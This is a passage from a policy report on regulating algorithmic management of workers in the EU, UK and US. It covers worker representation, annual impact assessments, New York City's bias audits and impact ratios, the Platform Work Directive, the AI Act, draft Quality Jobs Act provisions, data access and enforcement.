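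Algorithmic management can prevent workers from electing representatives. Some delivery companies run whole areas through an app that plans shifts, assigns orders and takes sickness reports, with no manager on site. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* reports that regional labour courts in Cologne, Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg ruled out works council elections at such sites. German law ties a works council to an establishment, which must have some institutionalised human management, and the courts did not consider instructions from an app enough. Riders may still be able to vote for a works council at a larger site that manages them, but those representatives might work in another city and have never met them.

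In the United Kingdom, employees of companies with at least 50 staff can obtain a right to information and consultation, but usually only if enough of them request it. Most workers will not start this formal procedure over an algorithmic management system they do not yet know about. Collins and Atkinson (2023), in *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain*, note that labour lawyers want workers to have a say in the deployment of these systems.

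EU rules at least require employers to inform workers who have no representatives. Article 26(7) of the AI Act covers affected workers as well as their representatives, and Article 14 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers directly about planned systems if they have no representatives. But emailing 2,000 pickers about a system does not amount to consulting them. Each could reply, but few would risk being the only one to complain.

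Lawmakers could instead require a one-off election of worker representatives. British law similarly requires an employer planning large-scale redundancies, where there is no union, to consult representatives whom the affected employees elect for that purpose. Pickers could choose three colleagues to examine the program, with paid time and protection from reprisals. These representatives would have less experience than a permanent works council and would need outside help, but they would know about the conveyor.

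Involvement can work in small firms even without formal rights. In *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance*, Brahm et al. (2026) ran a field experiment with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms, encouraging owners or managers to work with their employees on safety. The firms provided more safety training and had fewer and less severe accidents, without hiring more people. However, the experiment did not concern software, and employers and workers mostly share an interest in preventing accidents.

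The effects were stronger where managers knew about safety, each supervisor oversaw few people and staff turnover was low. A small workshop may meet these conditions, but a warehouse where one manager handles hundreds of pickers, many of whom will leave within the year, does not. Such a warehouse is also the kind of workplace where the settings of a scoring program most affect who keeps their job.

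## Impact assessments of a system's effects on the whole workforce

Pickers who try out a scoring program before the warehouse introduces it will probably notice that it ignores stoppages. They cannot yet know whether injuries will rise over the next year, or whether the night shift will get twice as many warnings as the day shift. Even after these things happen, each picker sees only her own record. Somebody has to combine the records, and the Oxford group's scheme assigns this job to the humans above the loop.

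The main tool is the impact assessment, which several laws already require. Most of these laws focus on data protection or hiring, and employers rarely have to change anything after a bad result. New York City was the first place to require published bias audits of commercial hiring software, with discouraging results.

### Harms that reviews of single decisions miss

Reviews on request happen only when someone complains. In the earlier example of a platform that wrongly suspended 300 drivers, 264 of the suspensions stood, mostly because few drivers appealed. An assessor can check a random sample of decisions instead. Suppose the warehouse has an old hall with unreliable belts and a new hall with good ones. The assessor checks 100 warnings from each hall against the maintenance records and finds that 40 were wrong in the old hall and 5 in the new one. A manager reviewing a single warning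 could have found that it was wrong, but not that warnings in the old hall were eight times as likely to be wrong. If most of the people in the old hall are women, the difference may also be unlawful discrimination.

Work can speed up without the program making any mistakes. If the program raises the target by 1 per cent a month, pickers who had to handle 100 items an hour in January will have to handle almost 113 a year later. Every warning they receive during that year may be accurate, so a reviewer may have nothing to correct.

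Injuries usually have individual explanations, such as a wet floor or a badly packed box. If injuries among a warehouse's 2,000 pickers rise from 40 one year to 60 the next, each of the 60 accident reports may look ordinary. But a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in twenty, so the warehouse should look for a common cause, such as the target.

Differences in pay can also grow too slowly for anyone to complain. Suppose the supermarket's scheduling program starts all cashiers on 30 hours a week, then cuts the hours of those who cannot work late by 1 per cent a month. Each cut shortens their week by at most 18 minutes, and few people would appeal over that. After two years these cashiers work fewer than 24 hours a week and earn about a fifth less than their colleagues.

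### What an impact ratio of 0.70 proves

New York's audits use a measure called the impact ratio, which compares how often a system selects people from different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the supermarket chain for trainee manager posts, and software passes 30 of the men and 21 of the women on to a recruiter. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the rate of the group that does best:

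21% ÷ 30% = 0.70.

In this pool, women were 30 per cent less likely than men to reach the recruiter, a ratio of 0.70. Under the "four-fifths rule", American regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, stress that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination.

One reason for caution is that the gap could have arisen by chance. With 100 people in each group, a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in seven even if the software treated men and women alike. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, it would occur less than once in 100,000 times.

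The ratio also does not account for who was suitable. If 30 of the men and 21 of the women had the retail experience the chain asked for, and the software picked exactly those people, it applied the chain's criterion without error, although the chain might still have to justify the criterion. The software can also have a perfect ratio while making more errors with one group than the other. Suppose 40 people in each group are suitable, and the software picks 30 men, all of them suitable, and 30 women, only 15 of them suitable. The impact ratio is 1.00, but a suitable man had a 75 per cent chance of being picked and a suitable woman had a 37.5 per cent chance.

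Missing data can reverse the result. Suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the possible effect of such gaps by assigning all the missing people to one group. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them all, it selected 21 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.58. If it selected all 20, the ratio rises to 1.14. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure could be well above or below 0.70.

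An audit's result also depends on which step the auditor measures. If the software passes women at 85 per cent of the men's rate, and the recruiter then invites them to interview at 85 per cent of the men's rate, each step meets the four-fifths rule, but the whole process, at 72 per cent, does not. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), New York's rules do not specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole process.

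For software that scores people instead of selecting them, the city's audits compare the share of each group that scored above the median. In the earlier hiring example, the recruiter read only the top 50 of 600 applications. An audit would compare the shares of men and women who scored in the top 300, and those shares could be similar even if there were hardly any women in the top 50.

For dismissals, an employer could make the ratio look harmless by counting the people who keep their jobs. If 2 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women are dismissed, the ratio of women's to men's retention rates is 96 ÷ 98, or 0.98, although women are dismissed twice as often. An assessment should therefore compare how often each group is harmed. Even then, a ratio of 0.70 is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination, and a ratio of 0.85 does not prove that a system is fair.

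### The annual assessment in the Oxford blueprint

Adams-Prassl and colleagues propose that employers examine much more than selection rates. Every year, an employer would assess how its algorithmic management affects working conditions. The assessment could include:

- the information about the system that the employer must give workers and applicants, such as its purpose, inputs and logic;
- a description and evaluation of its effects and risks, with figures on its operation where relevant;
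- the safeguards that the employer has kept or added;
- an evaluation of whether these safeguards work and suit the risks;
- an account of how the employer consulted workers and their representatives, and what it changed in response.

"Working conditions" would include at least access to assignments, earnings, health and safety, working time, promotion and contractual status. The employer would have to evaluate the risk of accidents, physical strain from badly designed work, and psychosocial harm such as stress. The list of working conditions does not mention discipline or dismissal by name, although the group's definition of algorithmic management does. They would usually fall under the list's final item, which covers other working conditions that national law regulates.

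At the warehouse, a useful assessment would report how many warnings the program issued in each hall, how many of them reviewers overturned, and how injuries and pay had changed. The employer would have to consult representatives when identifying risks and possible safeguards, and include their views. The assessment should also show if the pickers asked for a lower target and did not get one.

The employer would publish the assessment after removing confidential technical and commercial details. Representatives and regulators would get the full version, with measures to protect confidentiality. The EU directive on informing and consulting employees already lets employers share sensitive information with representatives in confidence.

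Repeating the assessment makes it possible to check the employer's promises. Suppose the first assessment finds that 40 per cent of warnings in the old hall are wrong, and the employer promises to credit stoppages. The second assessment has to evaluate that safeguard, so it should show whether the share of wrong warnings has fallen.

The proposal does not require the employer to stop using a system that does badly, even if it does badly twice. Other parts of the blueprint could help. The employer may use a system only if it can achieve its purpose proportionately, and two years of bad figures would be good evidence that it cannot. Adams-Prassl repeats in the 2026 brief that the employer would also have to inform workers again if the risk changed, and that representatives could bring collective claims. But someone would still have to use the figures to build a case. Lawmakers could make the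 consequence automatic, for example by barring the use of scores for discipline in the old hall until an assessment shows the warnings have become reliable.

The group wants employers to assess their own systems because lawmakers cannot foresee every harm when they write general rules. Although a law can ban cameras in all bathrooms, it cannot set the right picking target for every warehouse. The blueprint compares its approach with environmental impact assessments, which European law has required for certain projects since 1985.

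### Risks that appear only in use

Assessing a system before it is introduced can prevent harm. Atkinson and Collins argue that a legal duty to assess its effects on human rights at that stage, together with collective bargaining, could set limits that fit a particular workplace. Cefaliello, Moore and Donoghue (2023), in *Making algorithmic management safe and healthy for workers*, also want early assessments but argue that they are not enough.

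They criticise "safety by design", the idea that a manufacturer can foresee and remove a product's dangers while developing it. The car and medical industries use this approach, but it suits algorithmic management less well because the danger depends heavily on how an employer uses the product. A picking score is fairly harmless when a warehouse uses it to plan staff numbers, but much more harmful when the warehouse uses it to decide who loses their job. Software that learns can also change its outputs without anyone reprogramming it. Even if the software stays the same, new data can change how it affects people.

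Psychosocial harm is particularly hard to foresee. A designer who tests the program for two hours with experienced pickers will not learn how a new recruit feels about it at the end of a ten-hour shift in December. Cefaliello and colleagues discuss the loss of trust, skill and autonomy, as well as constant observation, faster work and fear of arbitrary discipline. They cite five online experiments by Tomprou and Lee, in which employees reported less trust in the employment relationship when algorithms had more power over decisions. Fear can also put workers in physical danger if they accept unsafe conditions to keep their jobs.

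EU law already requires employers to assess all risks to health and safety at work and to consult workers when planning new technology. That duty covers the warehouse's program in principle, but the law does not mention algorithmic management. Cefaliello and colleagues add that workers' representatives have no legal way to trigger a new assessment. They propose a continuous process in which workers can report new risks and the employer has to respond. This would usefully supplement the Oxford group's annual assessment, because a warehouse that issues 15,000 warnings a year can do a lot of harm between assessments. A law could, for instance, let representatives demand an early assessment if injuries rose by a quarter.

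Kelly-Lyth and Thomas (2023), in *Algorithmic management*, propose that the assessment begin at the design stage and continue through development and into use. They want it to add to general rules rather than replace them, since the employer would otherwise be regulating itself. They also propose judging the results against the Good Work Charter, which combines workers' legal rights with ethical principles.

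The charter comes from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research organisation. IFOW's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* explains that the institute began with discrimination but came to think that an assessment should consider all aspects of good work. The picking target shows why, since a program that speeds up men and women equally has an impact ratio of 1.00 no matter how many of them it injures.

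IFOW has turned the idea into guidance for employers and engineers. Thomas (2024) introduced a version for unions to use in collective bargaining and a practical guide for workplace representatives. Workers help foresee risks, choose responses and monitor the system afterwards. OECD's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, invites organisations to discuss pilots. This does not show that the method works, and published results from such pilots are hard to find.

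### Existing duties to assess

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an employer to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The employer must describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the data protection authority before it starts, and the authority can forbid the processing. An assessment can therefore lead to a system being blocked, but only if the employer admits that the risk is high.

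Adams-Prassl and colleagues criticise Article 35 on several grounds. It may not apply to anonymous data, so a chain that scores whole stores for union activity might not have to assess anything. Employers don't have to publish the results. They must seek the views of workers or their representatives only "where appropriate", a requirement that has proved very weak in practice. They must review an assessment when the risk changes, but don't have to do so every year.

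The Platform Work Directive corrects some of these faults. Article 8 classifies platforms' automated monitoring and decision-making as high-risk, so a platform cannot avoid the assessment by calling its system harmless. The platform must seek the views of the people who work through it and their representatives, and give the representatives the finished assessment.

Article 10 also requires an evaluation at least every two years, with the participation of workers' representatives. It examines how individual decisions made or supported by software have affected people, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Representatives receive the results, and workers and authorities can request them. The duty to change or abandon a system when someone's rights have been infringed also applies if the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination.

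A steadily rising target might cause neither problem. Pickers who work through a staffing app would then have to rely on the directive's separate health and safety rules, which require platforms to assess the risks of accidents and stress and forbid them to use software in a way that puts undue pressure on workers. Platforms have two years for each evaluation, so the first may not appear until 2028.

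**The AI Act** requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but only from some users of high-risk systems. Under *Article 27*, in the European Commission's official text, these are mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, along with organisations that use AI for certain credit and insurance purposes. A public hospital that manages its nurses with a high-risk system may have to do an assessment, but the warehouse and the supermarket do not. The organisation must report the results to the authority that supervises the market, but the article does not require it to consult workers. The requirement may also have no effect for another year, because the EU has postponed the main rules for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

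**California's privacy regulations** require larger businesses to assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions about people, including employees. They also cover some software that draws conclusions about workers from systematic observation. A business must complete the assessment before the processing starts and review it at least every three years. If the processing began before 2026, the assessment is due by the end of 2027. The business must involve the staff who run the processing, but need not involve the people whose data it processes. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing if its privacy risks outweigh its benefits, but the business itself decides whether they do.

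Adams-Prassl's brief also mentions a Californian employment law that requires an "Algorithmic Impact Assessment". This probably refers to AB 1651, a 2022 bill that the earlier blueprint lists as a proposal and that never became law.

| | Who writes it | Who sees it | Does a bad result stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford proposal | Employer, every year, in consultation with representatives | The public; representatives and regulators see the full version | Not by itself |
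| GDPR, Article 35 | Employer, before use | Authority, if a high risk remains | Authority can forbid the processing |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 8 | Platform, before use, after seeking workers' views | Representatives; authority as under the GDPR | As under the GDPR |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Platform, at least every two years, with representatives | Representatives; workers and authorities on request | Platform must act on infringements or a high risk of discrimination, if necessary by ending use |
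| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private organisations, before first use | Market surveillance authority | No express rule |
| California's privacy regulations | Business, before use, with a review every three years | Privacy agency gets a summary, and the full report on request | Business decides |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Independent auditor, every year | The public sees a summary | No |

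Article 10 comes closest to the Oxford proposal among the laws in force, but its evaluations are less frequent and not public. The proposal would extend regular assessments to ordinary employers.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.40 may keep using the software unless doing so violates other discrimination laws.

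Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used such software, and others may have sent notices by email or hidden their audits in obscure places.

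Employers could also decide that the law did not apply to them. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore buy the same program and have different duties, depending on how they describe its role, and outsiders cannot check the description. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing audit does not show whether an employer complied.

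Employers also had a reason not to publish their results. A published ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim, while an employer that published nothing was unlikely to attract attention. This may partly explain why the published results looked so good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright's team collected were above 0.8.

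Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 116 audits, all they could find up to November 2024. In 53 per cent of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 4 per cent of ratios are low and the low ones are spread at random, about 70 per cent of reports of that size will have at least one.

Many of the audits showed little about what employers did. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit based on few or none of its own applicants. One audit used scores from a random number generator. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. If all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, as in the calculation for the supermarket, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the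 milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, 28 per cent could have been.

Yearly renewal also worked badly. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report for 2024. Some companies or auditors overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Many reports did not identify the software version, so readers could not tell whether a better ratio came from a software fix or from different applicants. None of the audits dealt only with promotion, so they provide almost no information about people who already have jobs.

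The city's enforcement did not make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also found that 75 per cent of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software.

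Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law led some employers to avoid the software altogether, even without enforcement. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to publish the biases of their human recruiters. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

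### Whether self-assessment produces more than paperwork

Critics of impact assessments expect a firm that examines itself to fill in a form and carry on as before. The Oxford group answers that publication and worker participation make this harder. New York's public audits, which outsiders carried out, are a bad precedent for relying on publication, though the law gave workers no part in them.

Participation would address the problem that Wright and colleagues identified. Warehouse pickers know that the system scans their work and warns them about their performance, whereas a job applicant cannot know how a recruiter used a score. An employer would therefore struggle to persuade the pickers' representatives that no such system exists. The Oxford definition also covers software that only supports a decision, so the employer could not avoid coverage by giving the score slightly less weight.

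Representatives can also notice when an assessment is wrong. They know, for example, whether pickers really take all their breaks. They may also know that people hide minor injuries because an accident report could count against them, in which case a falling injury rate doesn't show that the work has become safer. Because they still work at the company, they have a reason to read next year's assessment too.

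An employer has better data on its staff than on applicants. It already records their hours, pay, warnings and usually their sex, so it has fewer gaps to fill than New York's auditors had. But many European employers hold no data on ethnicity. To look for differences between ethnic groups they would need a voluntary survey, and the answers would have the same kind of gaps the New York auditors faced.

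Taking part in an impact assessment does little for workers' representatives if the employer chooses what to measure and they cannot get other data. An employer could report a warehouse's average picking speed but leave out the number of warnings issued in each hall. Representatives therefore need the underlying figures and perhaps an expert's help. They also need some influence over what happens after the assessment, which consultation alone may not give them.

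The main readers of published assessments are likely to be unions, regulators and researchers. Wright and colleagues found that ordinary job seekers had trouble finding and using New York's audits. A warehouse picker who reads about a high injury rate may also need the job too badly to turn it down. But a researcher who compares 50 warehouses with the same program could discover that it causes the same problem in all of them, a pattern no single works council would see.

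Gerchick and colleagues recommend several changes to make such comparisons easier, including a central public register, a standard machine-readable format, and a duty to keep old reports available. Their team of six spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits. These changes require few resources and would improve the Oxford proposal.

Publication also discourages employers from looking for harm, because those that look hardest will find the most. If one warehouse checks 200 warnings against maintenance records and another checks none, only the first will have to report that many were wrong. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring every employer to report the same few figures, such as warnings per 100 workers, the share of warnings that a random check finds to be wrong, the injury rate, and median hours and pay for men and women. They could also give employers some protection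 from liability for problems that they find and promptly correct, but people whom the system has already harmed should still be able to get compensation.

The case for annual assessments is weakest in small firms. A workshop with 50 employees and one injury a year would need many years to learn whether its scheduling program had made work more dangerous. Publishing pay by group could also reveal what individuals earn. For such firms, lawmakers could instead require a short annual discussion with staff and have the vendor pool anonymous figures from all its small customers. Pooling made New York's audits less informative about large employers, but it may be the only way for a workshop of 50 to notice a pattern.

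## Coverage, access to data and enforcement

In the European Union, the warehouse picker's rights depend on who employs her. If she gets her shifts through a staffing app that counts as a digital labour platform, a person should have to decide on any suspension, and she can demand a review with a written reply within two weeks. If the warehouse employs her directly, the same program may score her in the same way, but she has neither right unless national law or the GDPR provides something similar.

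Even the fullest rights achieve little if nobody can get the data that would reveal a breach, or if no authority acts on it.

### Platform workers after the deadline

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, that all but four had missed the deadline. The four seem to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, since the Hungarian news site 444 filed its article *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) under those countries.

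About half of the other countries were debating legislation. France was still drafting its law, and its labour minister had announced the law would be late. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

In Germany the pressure came partly from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat saw an "urgent need for action" and called on the government to present a bill before the deadline. The Bundesrat also suggested making platforms employ food delivery riders directly. Many riders work for subcontractors, so the company that signs their contracts may have no influence over the app that manages the riders. The directive requires member states to give people who work through such intermediaries the same protection as everyone else, but riders in Germany have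 to wait for a national law that provides it.

A directive binds governments, and a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until national law implements it. If an app suspends a rider in Berlin this month, the rider can use the GDPR and German employment law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. But the rider cannot insist on the directive's two-week deadline for a review.

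Governments that are late in implementing a directive risk fines, though not soon. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistleblowers, more than three years after the deadline. On 2 December the Commission only urged member states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

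A survey of platform workers in Texas by the campaign group Human Rights Watch gives some idea of the harm the delay could do. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. That would mean roughly 15 per cent of all respondents lost access to work despite doing nothing wrong. These are workers' own accounts from a place with weaker employment law, but the survey was not limited to people who had appealed, so it avoids the main weakness of the Seattle figures.

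### What the GDPR and the AI Act leave open

The GDPR covers the directly employed picker, but Pape (2026) notes in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that it is open to interpretation whether and when employers may use certain kinds of monitoring. Member states may add their own rules on employees' data, so the answer can differ between a company's warehouses in different countries.

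The AI Act places most of its duties on companies that develop high-risk systems and fewer on employers that use them. A Commission study of March 2025 recognised that the Act does not create specific rights for workers, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive on Algorithmic Management*. The study found that existing EU law addresses only some of the risks of algorithmic management.

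Even the employer's limited duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems in employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the duties to inform workers about a system and to assign competent people to oversee it. Among other bans already in force, employers have been prohibited since February 2025 from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

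Postponement also increases the number of systems that may permanently escape the high-risk rules. Under Article 111 of the Act, these rules generally do not cover systems put on the market before the rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A private warehouse that installs a scoring program in 2026 could therefore use it into the 2030s without ever coming under the rules. The provision spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also gives employers a reason to buy systems early and avoid changing them.

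### The Quality Jobs Act

The planned Quality Jobs Act would extend some of the protections for platform workers to conventional employees. In a resolution of 17 December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces, since Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself. In Pape's summary, the directive should ensure transparency, human oversight, data protection and consultation, and protect workers' autonomy and mental health. The Commission replied by letter on 10 March 2026, according to its *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026).

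By then the Commission was already preparing a wider law. EU treaties require it to consult employers' organisations and unions twice before it proposes rules on working conditions. In the first round, 12 union bodies and 22 employers' organisations replied. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the second round ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026 and covered five areas: algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. Unions and employers could have negotiated a joint agreement, but their positions differed widely.

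#### Employers and unions

Employers' organisations doubt that more rules will create better jobs. BusinessEurope (2026), which represents employers across the EU, told the Commission in January that quality jobs "are a result of competitiveness". The German employers' confederation BDA argues in its *Position paper on the European Commission’s proposed Quality Jobs Act* (2026) that many EU and national laws already regulate AI at work, and that the EU must not add more bureaucracy. In its earlier *Position paper on AI and algorithmic management at work* (2026), BDA asked for cross-references between laws so that companies would not have to meet the same requirement twice.

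The request to spare employers duplicate forms is reasonable. The warehouse may already have to write a data protection impact assessment and a separate assessment of health and safety risks, and an annual study of the program's effects would repeat parts of both. Lawmakers could accept one document for all three. But none of these overlapping laws clearly requires the warehouse to find out whether its program warns the right people, and removing duplicate forms would not add that requirement.

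The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents 45 million workers, wants binding rules. Its demands in *Quality Jobs Act* (2025) include a mandatory role for unions in decisions to introduce AI, access to relevant data for workers' representatives, and a right for workers to challenge and overturn AI decisions. When the second consultation opened, the ETUC called the Commission's ideas "not ambitious enough" in a statement published by industriAll Europe. It objected in particular that the Commission was still considering non-legislative measures.

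In its reply to the first consultation, the ETUC insisted that the act come "without delay" (ETUC, 2026), but on 7 December 2026 it asked the Commission to postpone publication until the law deserved its name. Perhaps it feared that a weak proposal would be hard to strengthen later. Parliament and the member states can amend whatever the Commission proposes, but unions have less influence over 27 governments than over a text still being drafted.

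#### The leaked drafts

Several drafts leaked to journalists in early December 2026. The one described in Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) would

- ban algorithms from dismissing workers;
- let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm;
- ban the processing of workers' brain data and the tracking of their emotions;
- create an EU-wide right to disconnect from work outside working hours.

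The three drafts Politico saw are undated and not identical. One would require a human to decide on discipline as well as dismissal, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟拟立法限制AI读取员工脑数据，防范“职场脑力监控* (2026). If that version were adopted, a person would also have to decide on the picker's warnings, whereas the Oxford group would leave those to the machine.

All three drafts ban the use of AI on brain data to assess workers' cognitive abilities or monitor their mental state, but two allow employers to monitor fatigue, attention and stress for safety. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* that another draft would let governments permit further uses if these are "necessary for specific and duly justified purposes". There is good reason to allow a helmet that warns lorry drivers when they are falling asleep. But the same helmet can show which drivers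 concentrate least, so the exception also needs a rule on how employers may use the readings. The draft Stanciuc describes would make member states responsible for keeping employers' use of algorithmic management proportionate, in consultation with unions and employers.

The right to request a review may matter more than the ban on automated dismissal, because a union could request a review of the picker's formula itself, which would cover everyone who works at an unreliable belt. Its effect depends on who carries out the review, how quickly, and whether the program keeps issuing warnings in the meantime. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to guarantee independent human review and require employers to suspend harmful systems.

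None of this is law yet. On 9 December the Commission still planned to adopt the act on 15 December, but only as a proposal, which Parliament and the member states must then negotiate. Euronews' *IA au travail* (2026) describes the leaked text as a draft directive, so each country would have to write it into national law. The Platform Work Directive took almost five years from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to this month's deadline for national laws, which most countries missed. At the same pace, the directly employed picker would get her new rights around the end of 2031.

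### Pooling data to find a pattern

Drivers for Uber and Ola used the GDPR's right of access to request their personal data from the companies, and found it hard to get. They had support from a British drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain and pool their data. The combined records of several hundred drivers could show how the app distributes trips.

The companies did not give the drivers all the data they requested, so the drivers went to the Amsterdam District Court. Uber argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they wanted the data for a dispute over their employment status and for collective bargaining, not to check whether Uber was handling their data lawfully. The court rejected this argument in its rulings of 11 March 2021. It held that people do not have to give a reason for requesting their own data, and that a request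 is not abusive merely because a union can use the data.

The drivers still got much less than they had asked for. The court found many of the requests to Uber too vague and let Uber provide ratings only in anonymous form, to protect passengers. It went further against Ola, ordering it to disclose data behind drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles. Ola also had to explain the main criteria its program used to deduct money for trips classed as invalid, because the court found that these decisions were fully automated. Appeal rulings gave drivers more two years later, but an app has usually changed by then, so the data may describe a program that no longer exists.

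The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal could revive Uber's argument. It would let organisations refuse or charge for an access request if someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A company could then argue that a driver who shares data with a union is abusing the right. Turki reports that researchers at the European Trade Union Institute expect the whole package to weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

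#### Representatives' access to data

The Oxford group's fourth proposal would reduce the need for such detours by giving representatives access to the data of workers who agree, and letting them bring complaints on behalf of many workers at once. The GDPR already lets people authorise certain non-profit organisations to complain for them, but each country decides whether an organisation may act without that authorisation, and a union does not automatically qualify.

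Requiring each worker's agreement to share data protects privacy but weakens the evidence. Suppose a supermarket chain has 200 cashiers, 20 of whom have returned from parental leave. These 20 get one Saturday shift a month on average, and the others get two. If 60 cashiers share their rotas with the union, perhaps six will have returned from leave. Their rotas may show the gap, but the chain can reply that these six shared their rotas because they were unhappy with their hours, while the other 14 had nothing to complain about.

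Figures on all 200 cashiers would resolve that objection, and the union does not need their names. The employer could give it average shifts for each group, or rotas without names if the groups are too large for people to recognise their colleagues. A law could therefore require agreement only when representatives want a particular person's record. This would also fit the group's proposal for annual assessments, which need the same figures.

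#### Trade secrets

Employers and vendors often answer requests for data by claiming trade secrecy. They have a legitimate interest in keeping some of the information secret. A competitor could copy a program if it had the source code, and pickers who knew every detail of the scoring formula might choose light items to improve their results.

EU law does not let employers end the discussion by claiming trade secrecy. The Court of Justice has ruled out blanket refusals to explain fully automated decisions. Under the Trade Secrets Directive, workers' representatives can also lawfully acquire a trade secret by exercising their rights to information and consultation. The dispute is then about how far those rights extend, which is why an explicit right to data matters.

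Representatives seldom need the secret itself. To find the fault in the picker's score, they need to know that the program divides items by the length of the shift, and how many warnings there were in each hall. Neither fact would help a competitor much. If a case depends on the code, an independent expert could examine it and report the result without publishing the code. A formula that workers can exploit once they know it may also be a poor measure of their work, since it rewards behaviour such as choosing light items.

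### Who can enforce the rules

No single enforcer handles the whole problem, because the picker's score is personal data, her injury is a workplace safety issue, and her dismissal is a matter for an employment court. The table below compares the main enforcers in the EU. The details for inspectorates and courts vary by country.

| | What they can see | What they can order | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
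| Data protection authorities | Personal data and records, on demand | Correct or stop the processing | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Labour inspectorates | The workplace, its staff and accident records, often without notice | Remove dangers to health and safety | Set by national law |
| AI Act authorities, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Technical documentation and, in some cases, source code | Correct or withdraw a system | Generally up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
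| Courts | Evidence that the parties produce or must disclose | Disclosure, compensation and sometimes reinstatement | Mainly for disobeying an order |
| Unions and works councils | What colleagues report and employers must disclose | Nothing alone, but they can negotiate, complain or sue | None |

**Data protection authorities** can impose the largest fines. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. By comparison, two delivery companies in Italy each had to pay about €2.5 million in 2021. The Uber fine is the best evidence that a general ban on automated decisions can have serious consequences for an employer, despite Adams-Prassl's view that the right behind the ban has failed. But the fine goes to the state, so the drivers need a separate claim to recover their lost earnings. Data protection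 authorities are also poorly suited to disputes over workload. They can ask whether a warehouse needs to record every pause, but they have little basis for judging whether a pace of 100 items an hour is safe.

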